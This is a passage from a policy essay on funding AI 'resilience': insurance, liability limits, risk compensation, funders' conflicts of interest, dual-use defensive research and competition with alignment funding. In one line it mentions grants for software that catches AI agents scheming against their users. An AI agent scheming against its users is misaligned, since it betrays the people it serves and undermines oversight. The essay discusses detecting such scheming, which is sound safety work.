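Insurers could give individual companies a similar incentive. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many insurers stopped covering companies that didn't require a second proof of identity at login. But insurers tend to withdraw when they can't estimate the losses or when many customers might claim at once. After the September 11 attacks, many stopped covering terrorism, and Congress agreed in 2002 to have the government share the largest losses. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI. A government could offer to share those losses too, on condition that insured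 companies harden their systems, since an unconditional offer would encourage carelessness.

Liability rules can make AI companies pay for the harm they cause, but the rules work better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $10 million.

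### Could resilience become an excuse?

A company or government could point to better defenses as a reason to release dangerous models sooner. Suppose hardening halves the damage from each attack. If developers respond by releasing models that make attacks three times as frequent, total damage rises by half.

Jackson writes that his case for resilience is not an argument against prevention. But he also lists support for "national racing to increasingly advanced AI capability" among the benefits of resilience. Someone who thinks the race is the main danger would consider that a drawback.

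Research on car safety offers some reassurance that defenses don't encourage enough risk-taking to cancel out their benefits. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had saved no lives overall, because drivers who felt safer took more risks. Later studies mostly found that the extra risk-taking offset only a small part of the benefit. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because a reckless driver risks his own life, while an AI developer that releases a model too early leaves most of the risk to other people.

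The companies paying for resilience also have an interest in the outcome. OpenAI announced its $1 billion for cyberdefense as it launched GPT-6 Astra. It also funds outside policy research, and *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) lists the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which campaigns for DNA screening, among the recipients. These are sensible things to fund, and it seems fair for companies that create a risk to help pay to reduce it. But a group that depends on OpenAI's money may hesitate to argue that OpenAI should slow down.

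The OpenAI Foundation has the same problem on a larger scale. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that, at the end of 2025, almost all of the foundation's wealth was OpenAI equity and rights to more shares. A slowdown that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would cost the foundation about $17 billion, or 17 times the total grants it approved in those eight months.

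Funders can reduce this conflict by letting someone else choose the projects. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund set up by the UK's AI Security Institute, and Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI has no say in which projects are chosen. Governments could also state in advance which defenses must exist before a developer releases a certain kind of model, and have an independent body check that they are in place, so that developers couldn't simply cite better defenses as a reason to release.

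### Could defensive research teach attackers?

A program that studies how to stop a weapon can also train someone to use it. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory. He died before any trial, and a scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the country's defense program supplied the anthrax and the skills used in the attack.

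The usual reply is to control who gets the knowledge. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced that vetted developers and US government partners would get wider access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology. Anthropic wants governments to help developers verify users and detect misuse, so companies can safely give strong cyber tools to many more defenders. Vetting should stop most outsiders, but it may not stop insiders like Ivins, who had worked at the laboratory for decades.

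The risk also varies widely between defenses. Funders who are unsure could start with those that reveal little, such as respirator stockpiles, and ask for a stronger case before paying for the rest.

### Could resilience take money and people from alignment?

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, is still a small field. The Alignment Project, which Business Today called one of the largest funds for independent AI safety research, had more than £27 million including OpenAI's contribution. Moving £5 million from the fund to air filters would take away almost a fifth of its money and protect only a tiny share of the world's schools.

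Some resilience work already draws on the same funding sources as AI safety research. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists biosecurity and cybersecurity projects alongside software to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, all supported by a fund backed by AI companies. Zaremba writes that early staff at OpenAI thought a good future depended mainly on solving alignment, and that they now see it as only one part of what is needed. A donor could read that as a reason to give less to alignment, although Zaremba calls it critical and includes model safety in his program. In September 2026, the foundation also added Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, to its board.

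The competition for people is weaker, because ventilation engineers and water operators mostly have different skills from alignment researchers. The overlap is greatest among security specialists, whom AI companies also need to keep their own models contained.

Governments could avoid most of the conflict by paying for physical defenses from health and infrastructure budgets, which are thousands of times larger than alignment funds. That would leave the limited AI safety money for work that health ministries and water companies are unlikely to fund.
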